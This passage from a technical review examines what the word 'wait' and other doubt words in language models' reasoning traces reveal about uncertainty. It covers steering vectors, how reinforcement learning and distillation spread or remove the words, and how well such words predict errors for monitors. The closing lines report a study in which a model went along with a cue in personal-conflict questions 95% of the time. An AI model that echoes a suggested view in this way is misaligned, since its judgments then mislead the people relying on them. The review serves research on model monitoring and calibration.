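Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, found another complication. A vector built by subtracting averages overlaps considerably with activity common to all reasoning, reflective or not. Weakening it can therefore harm reasoning as well as reflection. They removed the overlapping part $\mu$ from the vector and then reduced only what remained, a direction $d$ of length 1:

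$$h' = h - (1 - \alpha)(d \cdot h)\,d$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the component along $d$. On MATH-500, the intervention shortened the traces of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by 21.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. On the 350 of those problems not used to build or tune the vector, it shortened traces by 23.4% and raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Across three models and two benchmarks, traces shortened by an average of 16.9%. The internal basis of unneeded reflection therefore seems at least partly separable from the rest of the reasoning.

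### What steering does to accuracy

If steering made the model write more doubt words without checking more, accuracy should stay the same. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured both accuracy and length. They compared activations at the token just before a "wait", often a full stop, with activations at the same kind of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. This rules out differences due to the token itself. The table gives results for two models trained on R1's traces, with the vector from this comparison weakened, left alone or strengthened.

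| Model and test | Accuracy (%), weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened | Tokens, weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.4 | 3,716 | 4,755 | 9,458 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 27.3 | 29.2 | 33.5 | 5,229 | 6,118 | 8,132 |
| 1.5B, GPQA-Diamond | 13.8 | 14.0 | 18.9 | 3,795 | 4,250 | 7,496 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 2,439 | 3,585 | 8,959 |
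| 7B, AIME 2024 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 3,319 | 4,558 | 5,684 |
| 7B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.5 | 27.1 | 34.6 | 3,120 | 3,696 | 6,513 |

Strengthening the vector raised accuracy in all six rows and weakening it lowered accuracy in all six, so the vector controls more than wording. On MATH-500, strengthening it made the 7B model use two and a half times as many tokens but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Weakening it cut token use by about a third and raised the error rate from 7.3% to 8.8%. The GPQA-Diamond results are harder to interpret because the 1.5B model scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many responses contained no usable answer.

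The paper's reported gain of up to 12% came from an ordinary 7B Qwen model, whose MATH-500 accuracy rose from 44.8% to 56.8%. Models already trained to reflect gained much less.

Extra length could explain some of the improvement, so Zhu and colleagues compared steering with adding "wait" whenever the model stopped early. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model scored 85.5% with the added "wait", using about 10,100 tokens, and 87.4% with steering, using about 9,500. Steering did slightly better at a similar length, though the researchers had tuned its strength on a tenth of the data. It may have done better because the vector influences the model throughout the trace, while the added word acts only at the end.

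Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, got a weaker result. They gave two small models school arithmetic problems with flawed solutions, followed by a single cue. After "Wait", Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in 36.0% of cases and Gemma3-4B in 58.7%. After "Answer", which calls for an immediate reply, the rates were 3.7% and 15.7%. Adding a reflection vector to the activations at the cue raised accuracy, but less than writing a reflective word did. Subtracting the vector had a larger effect, and the researchers conclude that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce. This difference may be weak evidence about reflection, because almost any disturbance can make a model perform worse, while improvement requires it to find the error.

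Their search for other cues tested words that don't express doubt, which the experiments with added doubt did not. Qwen reached 46.2% accuracy with "Then", ten points higher than with "Wait", and Gemma reached 58.8% with "Furthermore", about the same as with "Wait". The scoring favoured longer responses because a matching number anywhere in the text counted as correct. Even so, the results fit the earlier evidence that other words can have the same effect as "wait".

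Steering thus shows that internal states can cause a model to write doubt words and re-check its work, but it has not shown that those states are uncertainty. Ward and colleagues found a direction that triggers backtracking but poorly predicts when backtracking will occur. The signal in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* predicts errors well, but changing it did not help the model correct them. A convincing case would need one internal signal that both tracks uncertainty and causes expressed doubt. In the pencil model, that signal would be stronger at points where continuations divide between 398 and 408, and weakening it there would make "Wait" less likely.

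## Where the habit comes from and what reinforcement learning does to it

A model that writes "Wait" may have copied the word from its training data, or reinforcement learning may have built up the habit because attempts containing the word earned more reward. The best-known evidence for the second explanation comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and *Nature* published that September.

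R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words that three experts had chosen, including "mistake", "but" and "check", and the total rose five- to sevenfold. The company took this as evidence that a model with the right incentives will develop problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it.

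The name "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. While solving the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The published excerpt leaves out the lines just before this remark and stops before the answer. The steps shown after the remark repeat earlier ones that were already correct, so the excerpt doesn't show whether starting again fixed anything.

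The word counts are also hard to interpret. Kou and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not adjust them for length, and R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, which would make almost any word more frequent per response. The spike in "wait" came around when DeepSeek doubled the response length limit at step 8,200, and length and accuracy both jumped. Length alone probably can't explain how "wait" went from nearly absent to frequent, but it may explain much of the rise in the ten-word total.

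### Base models that already re-check

Within three months, several groups objected that models reflect before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "Aha!" in one solution, and in a problem about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it reflected.

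For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2 models. They gave each checkpoint reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and let it continue. The checkpoints recovered at least once in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and test when the faulty reasoning came from elsewhere, and in 154 of 240 when it was the model's own. Accuracy generally improved with more pretraining.

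One recovery in a whole test set is a lenient standard, and the researchers counted every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake. They also supplied the "Wait,", so the experiment shows that a base model can make use of the word, but not that it would write it unprompted. Kou and colleagues found "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens in output from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model, and never in output from the three later models they tested from the same line.

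*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such early behaviour affects later improvement, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two 3-billion-parameter base models started at a similarly low level and went through identical reinforcement learning. The Qwen model, which already checked its work and backtracked, reached about 60% accuracy, while the Llama model, which rarely did either, reached about 30%.

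The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama model on examples of checking and backtracking and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama caught up with Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as those that ended in correct ones, but placeholder text of the same length did not help, so reinforcement learning evidently needed some checking to build on.

Training did not require the model to keep describing its checks. Late in training, the Qwen model stopped writing verdicts such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions another replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model learned complex self-correction without adopting the "Wait, wait" tone.

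### How a reward for right answers can strengthen a word

DeepSeek's training method, which scores each attempt at a question against the rest of its group, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In a group of $G$ attempts, the score, or advantage, of an attempt with reward $r_i$ is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the attempt receives this advantage. Training makes each token more likely in the context where it appeared if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the pencil model makes four attempts and two of them give 408. With a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

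| Attempt | Reasoning | Answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes 58, then "Wait", re-checks and gets 68 | 408 | +1 |
| 2 | Writes 68, then "Wait, so that's 408", with no check | 408 | +1 |
| 3 | Writes 58 and adds up | 398 | −1 |
| 4 | Writes 58 and adds up | 398 | −1 |

"Wait" gets +1 twice, although it did nothing in the second attempt, which succeeded because the model multiplied correctly the first time. The sentence "I need 17 × 24" opens all four attempts, so it gets +1 twice and −1 twice, and the effects roughly cancel. The method favours words that are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, whether or not they contributed to the success.

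In a group of four, this can happen by luck. If the idle "Wait" had appeared in the third attempt instead of the second, the word would have received +1 and −1. Over thousands of groups, training raises the probability of a word unrelated to success about as often as it lowers it. A useless word becomes steadily more common only if it tends to appear with something useful, such as a re-check. Opening the same re-check with "Next" would receive the same credit, but a model that rarely writes "Next" there produces few such attempts for training to reinforce.

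Kou and colleagues argue that this process strengthens the link between the word "Wait" and the re-check that follows it, not the link between a mistake and the word. A model could therefore start writing "Wait" where nothing is wrong. They also consider whether the habit could arise by luck, as in B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment on "superstition" in pigeons, where chance rewards reinforced behaviour that had not produced them. If luck were the cause, larger groups should produce fewer empty habits, because their advantages are less noisy. They planned an experiment to test this but did not run it.

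Training can also reinforce only what the model writes. If a word appears once in half a million tokens, hardly any group of attempts will contain it, so training will rarely reinforce it. Reinforcement learning should therefore be much better at making a word more common than at introducing one.

Training can also make "wait" more common by making responses longer. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.002 in a wrong answer of 500 tokens, but only −0.0005 in one of 2,000 tokens. Training thus discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow, which leaves more room for "wait". When the researchers removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and reasoning performance held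 up. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not show the division by length, so it is uncertain how much of the growth in R1-Zero's responses this explains.

### Where the word enters a model

To find out where "wait" comes from, Kou and colleagues compared 120 models and any public checkpoints from earlier stages of their training. The table groups the models whose starting point they could measure. A model counts as writing "wait" if it does so at least 0.05 times per thousand tokens, except in the second row, where the threshold is 0.5.

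| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Later training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The first row is zero-RL, or reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Across these 18 runs, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% but wrote "wait" only four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. (The low starting score is partly due to the prompt format.) In three runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, the models didn't switch to another expression of doubt either. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" stayed absent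 as sentence openers, and nearly all the listed openers that did appear were "however".

Fine-tuning on traces had the opposite effect. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces went from almost never using "wait" to using it 3.25 times per thousand tokens. R1 had also learned from traces in this style. In one sample DeepSeek published from its training data, the reasoning about a short poem ending "was tentacles all along" includes "Hmm, ending with that specific line suggests a twist". A model trained on this text learns to write "Hmm" by imitation, even where there is no calculation to check.

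The fourteenth model, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, also learned from traces, but they came from a later version of R1. It opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that models copy the particular words in the traces they learn from.

OLMo-3's use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining that uses a more selective mix of data. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7% in the same stage. The reasoning traces in the mix are the likely source of the word, but other parts of the mix changed too, so the comparison doesn't identify which documents were responsible. Not every new "wait" expressed doubt. Experts examined 27 uses from this stage and judged 15 to be reflective.

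General-Reasoner, trained from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, was the only zero-RL model that took up the word "wait". The base wrote it once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The same recipe on a 14-billion-parameter base produced a rate of only 0.04. In Kou and colleagues' own run from the 4-billion-parameter base, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and ended at 0.03. They suspect that the habit was latent in the smaller base because Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data, though it is not known whether that data contained reasoning traces.

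The 18 runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters and did not include R1-Zero, so this evidence doesn't directly refute DeepSeek's account. But the examples from DeepSeek-V3-Base show that R1-Zero's base model could already write "Wait" in the relevant sense. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made this rare use of the word more common rather than created it.

### What happens to a word the model already has

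The effect of reinforcement learning on an inherited "wait" varies. In the table, a value of 1 would mean the word's rate per thousand tokens did not change.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Rate afterwards, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | Released RL-Zero recipe | 2.50 |
| MiMo-7B base | Released RL-Zero recipe | 1.34 |
| OLMo-3 7B base | Kou and colleagues' GRPO recipe, 400 steps | 0.81 |
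| OLMo-3 7B after fine-tuning | Released Think recipe | 1.17 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B after fine-tuning | Released Think recipe | 0.94 |

The first and third rows start from the same model. By step 400, the released recipe had already raised the rate to 1.58 times its starting value, while the other recipe had lowered it. The other recipe had no KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Kou and colleagues classed the result of adding a small penalty as undetermined, so they can't say which difference between the recipes matters.

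The released OLMo-3 recipe also changed how the model used "wait". On one problem, the base model wrote it 10 times in 2,162 tokens, in questions such as "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764 tokens, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which only restates a correct value. The average length of sentences beginning with "wait" fell from 11.8 words to 6.1. In the planted-error test, the same training made "wait" a better indicator of whether a step was wrong, even though these changes make it look more like a habit.

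The word's frequency also depended heavily on the prompt. After training, the model wrote "wait" 17.1 times per thousand tokens on school arithmetic problems but only 0.22 times on MMLU-Pro, where the prompt contained five worked examples. A low count may therefore reflect the format of the question more than how sure the model is.

### Planting the word and watching it disappear

Comparing released models leaves many differences uncontrolled, so Kou and colleagues trained the habit into a model themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not use "wait", on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in more than three million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

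The researchers tested whether "wait" disappeared only because responses became shorter, and concluded, by a rule they had set in advance, that training penalised the word itself. Length was a possible explanation because, before the reinforcement learning, 48.4% of the model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward. This strongly favoured shorter responses, and the average fell from 2,466 tokens to 767, so "wait" might have disappeared along with a long-winded style. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. The rate of "wait" still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01 per thousand tokens, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

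That wording is too strong, because the reward depended only on the answer. The model's older style of solving problems, which lacked the word, may have worked better and displaced whatever the 512 traces had added. A parallel run supports this in part. When the planted opener was "Next,", which expresses no doubt, reinforcement learning removed 88% of it. But it removed "Wait," completely, so the choice of opener made some difference. Some pressure on length also remained, since 23.3% of responses reached even the higher limit at the start.

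The planted habit also had little effect on the model's final accuracy. In two runs from the same base without any planting, reinforcement learning brought accuracy to 74.4% and 74.2%, close to the 77.6% reached by the model that had learned to use the word and then stopped.

Large gains in accuracy therefore do not require "wait", at least in models of this size working on mathematics. A high count of the word also does not show that reinforcement learning taught a model to reflect, since the base model may already have used it. Anyone reporting an "aha moment" would need to say how often the base model used the word.

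Even if some models reason well without doubt words, a model that inherited them may still need them. When Huang and colleagues banned these words completely in a model trained on R1's traces, its accuracy on AMC 2023 fell by 10.8 points.

### Training that removes expressed doubt

Some newer training methods reduce expressed doubt as a side effect. In self-distillation, one model plays two roles. As the student, it answers a question $x$ unaided. As the teacher, it sees the same question plus extra information $c$, such as the correct solution, and assigns its own probabilities to each next token of the student's answer $y$. Training reduces the gap between the two:

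$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the student's text so far. Suppose the student has correctly written 68 but isn't sure, and gives "Wait" a probability of 40%. The teacher, which is given the answer, 408, gives "Wait" 2%. Training then pushes the student to carry on without checking, even though it won't have the solution when it meets a new problem. After a wrong 398, the teacher might favour "Wait" instead, so the method trains the student to doubt only where a model given the answer would.

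In the 100-problem test where Kim and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the solution, they also included two intermediate cases. The last column is their count of ten doubt words divided by response length.

| What the model saw besides the question | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Doubt words per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 14.0 |
| The solution without its reasoning trace | 78 | 12,036 | 13.3 |
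| A response written with the solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning trace | 98 | 1,873 | 4.7 |

When the model saw the full solution, its responses were a seventh as long and used doubt words a third as often per word. Its use of these words therefore depends on what it has been told, which would be odd if they were purely performative. This reading doesn't easily explain the second row, where seeing the solution without its reasoning raised accuracy to 78% but barely changed how often the model expressed doubt.

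Kim and colleagues then trained the same model by self-distillation and tested it on competition problems that were not in the training data. When the teacher was given the full solution, performance fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC, and made doubt words more frequent. Hiding the reasoning part of the solution from the teacher made the drop from self-distillation smaller but did not eliminate it. Updating the teacher along with the student made the drop larger, probably because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

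Accuracy fell most on unfamiliar problems. As described earlier, self-distillation did well in mathematics with up to 128 training problems, making responses up to eight times shorter in Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. But the model's accuracy dropped on AIME 2024 and MATH500, and it dropped more when the model had trained on fewer problems. Someone who tested the model only on the kind of problem it had practised would have seen it get faster without losing accuracy.

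Training a model only to write shorter traces can do similar harm. Zavidnyi and colleagues studied a model trained with a strict length limit, which scored about 30 points below the original on AIME problems. But some expressions of doubt seem unnecessary. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B wrote fewer doubt words after ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy on outside problems stayed about the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that methods for shortening traces should remove padding but keep the expressions of doubt that help a model revise its beliefs.

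Self-distillation and the planting experiment both removed doubt words, but accuracy fell under self-distillation and rose in the planting experiment. The most likely reason is that the two kinds of training rewarded different things. Reinforcement learning scored the model on answers it had reached unaided, so any checking it needed could survive in other words. Self-distillation trained the model to imitate a version of itself that already had the answer and so had little need to check. The starting points also differed. The model in the planting experiment had picked up "wait" from 512 short traces, while the model used for self-distillation had learned almost all its long reasoning from text full of the word. Kim and colleagues' penalty on doubt words lowered accuracy in the latter model under GRPO, which suggests that this difference matters too.

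## What expressed doubt tells a reader or a monitor

Most people who read "Wait, is that right?" in a trace have only the text and can't train a probe or run a hundred continuations. They might infer that the answer is more likely to be wrong, that the model is still undecided, or that it checked its work. One of these inferences can be right while another is wrong. In the pencil trace, "Wait" follows a mistake and introduces a real check, but the final answer is right.

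Each inference also needs its own kind of evidence. A researcher can link the word to wrong answers by collecting many traces, marking the answers and counting how often the word appears with wrong ones. Showing that the model is undecided requires forcing answers, resampling or reading the activations at the point where the word appears. Showing that a check took place requires reading what the model wrote after the word and determining whether it could have changed the answer.

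### Words that predict wrong answers

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, searched for words that are more common in reasoning traces with wrong answers. The models they used, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about 70% of the 4,428 mathematics problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark, but only about 9% of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that covers many fields.

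For each word, the researchers divided the model's accuracy on traces containing it by the model's average accuracy on the benchmark. For R1 on Omni-MATH, the ratio was 0.42 for "guess" and 0.51 for "stuck". R1 averaged 72.5%, so it was right in only about 30% of the traces where it wrote "guess". Claude's ratio for "guess" was 0.80, or about 55% accuracy, so the word was a much weaker sign of a wrong answer in Claude than in R1.

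They then tested a simple rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five most harmful words and right otherwise. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, the rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam. A cut-off on the models' stated confidence in their answers scored only 0.065 and 0.085.

That comparison probably makes the words look more informative than they are, because the researchers chose them from the same traces. Their list of 25 harmful words also includes "four", "per", "positions" and "constraints", which express no doubt. Some of these words are typical of counting problems, and discrete mathematics was the area of Omni-MATH where both models did worst. The list may therefore reflect the subject of the question as well as the model's doubt. Neither "wait" nor "hmm" is among the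 25. The method records only whether a word appears in a trace at all, so a word that appears in nearly every trace provides little information.

Ordinary hedging was a weak signal of whether an answer was right. On Omni-MATH, the correlation between a right answer and the share of sentences containing words such as "might" or "perhaps" was −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 and −0.04. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. The models hedged in about 20% of sentences on the harder benchmark, compared with 10% on the easier one, a small increase given that accuracy fell from 70% to 9%.

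Other studies mostly find a link in the same direction. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studied models labelling classroom talk, found tentative language such as "I think" more often in the reasoning behind wrong labels. The paper describes this language both as filler that hides flawed reasoning and as a sign of successful calibration. Under either description, tentative language would appear more often with wrong labels, so the finding can't show whether the doubt is sincere.

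Nyandwi and Mathur (2026) found in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* that reasoning training made admissions of uncertainty three to seven times more common, but that these admissions had a weak or negative association with right answers. They treat this as a flaw in the training. Someone trying to spot errors can use a negative association but not a weak one.

### Counting doubt words or measuring length

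Traces with wrong answers tend to be longer, so they contain more of most words. A count of "maybe" might therefore be an indirect measure of length.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*. They scored each measure by how often it ranked the wrong answer as more suspect in random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, where guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for OpenThinker2-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The second column counts occurrences of the 50 tokens at which the model's predictions have the highest average entropy, and the last uses the probability the model gave to its own text.

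| Question set | Trace length | 50 high-entropy tokens | Best single word | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.4 ("maybe") | 84.4 |
| MedQA | 79.5 | 78.9 | 77.1 ("maybe") | 80.1 |
| SciQ | 74.9 | 75.7 | 74.3 ("Alternatively") | 75.6 |
| SuperGPQA | 61.6 | 62.8 | 61.9 ("maybe") | 61.9 |
| Average of ten sets | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 74.4 |

Counting one word did nearly as well as using the model's own probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The result is slightly too favourable, because the researchers picked the best word for each set after seeing which answers were right. Adding length to the count of 50 tokens raised the average only from 73.8 to 73.9, and length alone averaged 72.8.

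Stated confidence did much better in Devic and colleagues' tests than in Vanhoyweghen and colleagues', with average scores within two or three points of those for trace length. Question difficulty may explain the difference, since Devic and colleagues' models got between 37% and 90% of the questions right. Combining stated confidence with trace length gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons, so the two carry partly different information.

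Comparing traces of equal length is a more direct way to separate the wording from the length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) made this comparison statistically for two tasks. On one, traces with wrong answers had about 0.4 more hedges per thousand characters than those with correct answers. On the other, the difference could easily have been chance. Self-corrections had no clear link to accuracy on either task. Hedging may therefore carry some information beyond length, but not reliably.

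Trace length is also a limited guide to whether an answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the two groups overlapped too much for length to show whether a particular trace was right. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no link between length and accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, and Devic and colleagues also found a weaker link on questions that their models mostly got wrong.

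The meaning of length also varies across tasks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models and found that length predicted errors less well on a benchmark other than the one used to set up the predictor, with scores falling by 8 to 22 points. On MATH-500, length predicted errors about equally well in models with and without reasoning training (average scores of 87.2 and 87.8), and the highest score came from a model without it. The paper therefore disputes Devic and colleagues' view that length becomes informative only through reasoning training.

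### When the doubt is missing

A reasoning trace that expresses no doubt may be more informative than one that does. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) divides the amount of hedging in a trace by the amount of explicit checking. Traces with no hedging made up about a quarter of the 5,455 responses it collected from seven models, and 96.1% of those unhedged responses had the right answer.

The paper raises this figure to 99.4% after a review of the 54 apparent errors attributed most of them to faulty grading or ambiguous questions. But the review covered only answers marked wrong. Faulty grading can also mark wrong answers right, so the corrected figure is probably too high. How often the rule applies also depends on the model. It hardly ever applies to Google's Gemini, which produced only seven traces without hedging across all three benchmarks.

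Small models can be confident in steps that are wrong. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (*TrigReason*, 2026) examined small reasoning models on ten problems that larger models handled much better. They called a step overconfident if the model gave more than 85% of its tokens a probability above about 95%. Of the clearly faulty steps, 94.6% met this standard, compared with 38.1% of all steps. They suggest that an overloaded model completes familiar patterns mechanically. In the pencil trace, "17 × 4 = 58" could be a mistake of this kind.

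Their system therefore switches to a larger model when a step is overconfident or when words such as "wait" and "hmm" appear in several steps in a row. With a third trigger at the start of each problem, it matched the larger models' accuracy. This result doesn't show how much the hesitation trigger contributed, but the trigger is a sensible use of a weak signal, because a false alarm only adds some computation.

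Measures that use the model's probabilities throughout a trace may do better than single words. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* used the shape of the model's uncertainty over the trace, such as its slope, to predict whether the answer was right. Its best score was 0.807 on the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5. The models and tasks differ from those in the studies of doubt words, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

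### What one "wait" is worth

The planted-error test in OLMo-3 makes it possible to put a number on a single "wait". Let $p$ be the share of steps that are wrong, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a step is wrong, depending on whether "wait" follows it:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no wait}) = \frac{p(1-H)}{p(1-H) + (1-p)(1-F)}$$

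If one step in ten is wrong, 1,000 steps contain 100 wrong steps and 900 correct ones. Before RL-Zero, "wait" follows 47.1% of the wrong steps and 19.9% of the correct ones. After RL-Zero, the rates are 73.7% and 25.4%.

| | "Wait" after a wrong step | "Wait" after a correct step | Chance of error after "wait" | Chance of error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL-Zero | 47 | 179 | 21% | 7% |
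| After RL-Zero | 74 | 229 | 24% | 4% |

Even after training, about three in four of these "waits" follow a correct step, so a reader who treated each one as a sign of a mistake would usually be wrong. Training made a bigger difference to steps without a "wait", where the chance of an error fell by almost half. This is consistent with *SELFDOUBT*, where traces without hedging were highly accurate.

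The result depends heavily on how common errors are. If 1% of steps are wrong, a "wait" from the trained model raises the chance of an error to 3%. If 30% are wrong, it raises the chance to 55%. A reader therefore needs to know roughly how often the model makes mistakes on this kind of problem to learn much from a "wait".

The calculation also assumes that the model reacts to all kinds of its own mistakes as often as it reacts to planted arithmetic errors. If it reacts to its own mistakes less often, the true hit rate is lower, and a step without a "wait" is more likely to be wrong than the table shows.

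Repeating the calculation for every "wait" in a passage would also be a mistake. Two "waits" from the trained model would raise the chance of an error from 10% to 48% if they were independent. But Kou and colleagues found that after training, about a fifth of the occurrences of the word continued a chain such as "Wait, wait", in which the second word adds little or no new evidence.

These figures concern the step before "wait", not the final answer. If "wait" leads the model to find and fix the mistake, the answer may be more likely to be right than it would have been without it. Traces with many "waits" can still end in wrong answers more often, because they tend to be the ones where the model had difficulty.

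### Why the same word needs measuring again

The two rows of the table come from the same model at two stages of training. A monitor calibrated before RL-Zero would estimate a 7% chance of error for a step without a "wait", but the trained model's rate is 4%. The monitor would also raise more alarms after training, because "waits" rise from 226 to 303 per 1,000 steps, and some of the increase comes from correct steps.

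How well expressed doubt predicts an error also depends on which words a monitor counts. Kou and colleagues' results imply that the chance of an error after any marker on their longer list is about 15% before training and 19% after training, compared with 21% and 24% for "wait" alone. A monitor that counts more words can catch more errors but raises more false alarms.

Even the sampling settings affect how often a model expresses doubt. Lowering the temperature makes its choice of tokens less random. At a temperature of 1.0, the trained model wrote "wait" about 12 times per thousand tokens. At 0.6, it wrote the word 76.5 times per thousand, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. An operator who changed only this setting might conclude that the model had become far less sure of itself.

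*Oops, Wait* found that the words that help predict whether an answer is right depend more on how a model was trained than on its size. In three models of different sizes trained on R1's traces, "Wait" had the strongest association with wrong answers. In QwQ-32B, the strongest was "Alternatively", whose average probability at the start of a paragraph was 7.8% in traces with right answers and 17.8% in traces with wrong ones. A monitor tuned to "Wait" on one of those three models could therefore miss the best warning word in QwQ-32B.

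Remeasuring the rates isn't difficult for a developer or operator who can run the model on problems with known answers. The planted-error test needs only the model's output and a list of words. But someone who uses a model through a website may not know when the developer has replaced it with a new version.

### Whether the model is still undecided

Doubt markers can predict errors without showing that the model is undecided when it writes them. They are about as common after the commitment boundary as before it, so the model's answer, right or wrong, may already be stable when a marker appears.

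Some evidence does link the words to confidence. *Oops, Wait* reports correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 between models' stated confidence and their use of words associated with right and wrong answers. But its rank correlations include exactly 1 in two of the four models, 0.9 in another and 0.829 in the last, which suggests that the paper compared only five or six groups of averaged traces. Averaging removes most of the variation between traces, so the correlations are little evidence of how well a reader could judge a single trace. Stated confidence is also text generated by the model rather than a direct measurement of its internal state.

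The probe results from Boppana and colleagues better show what a reader could infer. Using the shares worked out earlier, a reader who sees R1 question or change its course in an MMLU trace should raise their estimate of the chance that the probe was not highly confident throughout that trace, but only from about 72% to 85%.

A trace can also read like deliberation when the outcome is almost certain from the start. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 descriptions of personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. When the question included a cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with that view in 95% of cases, compared with 37% without the cue.

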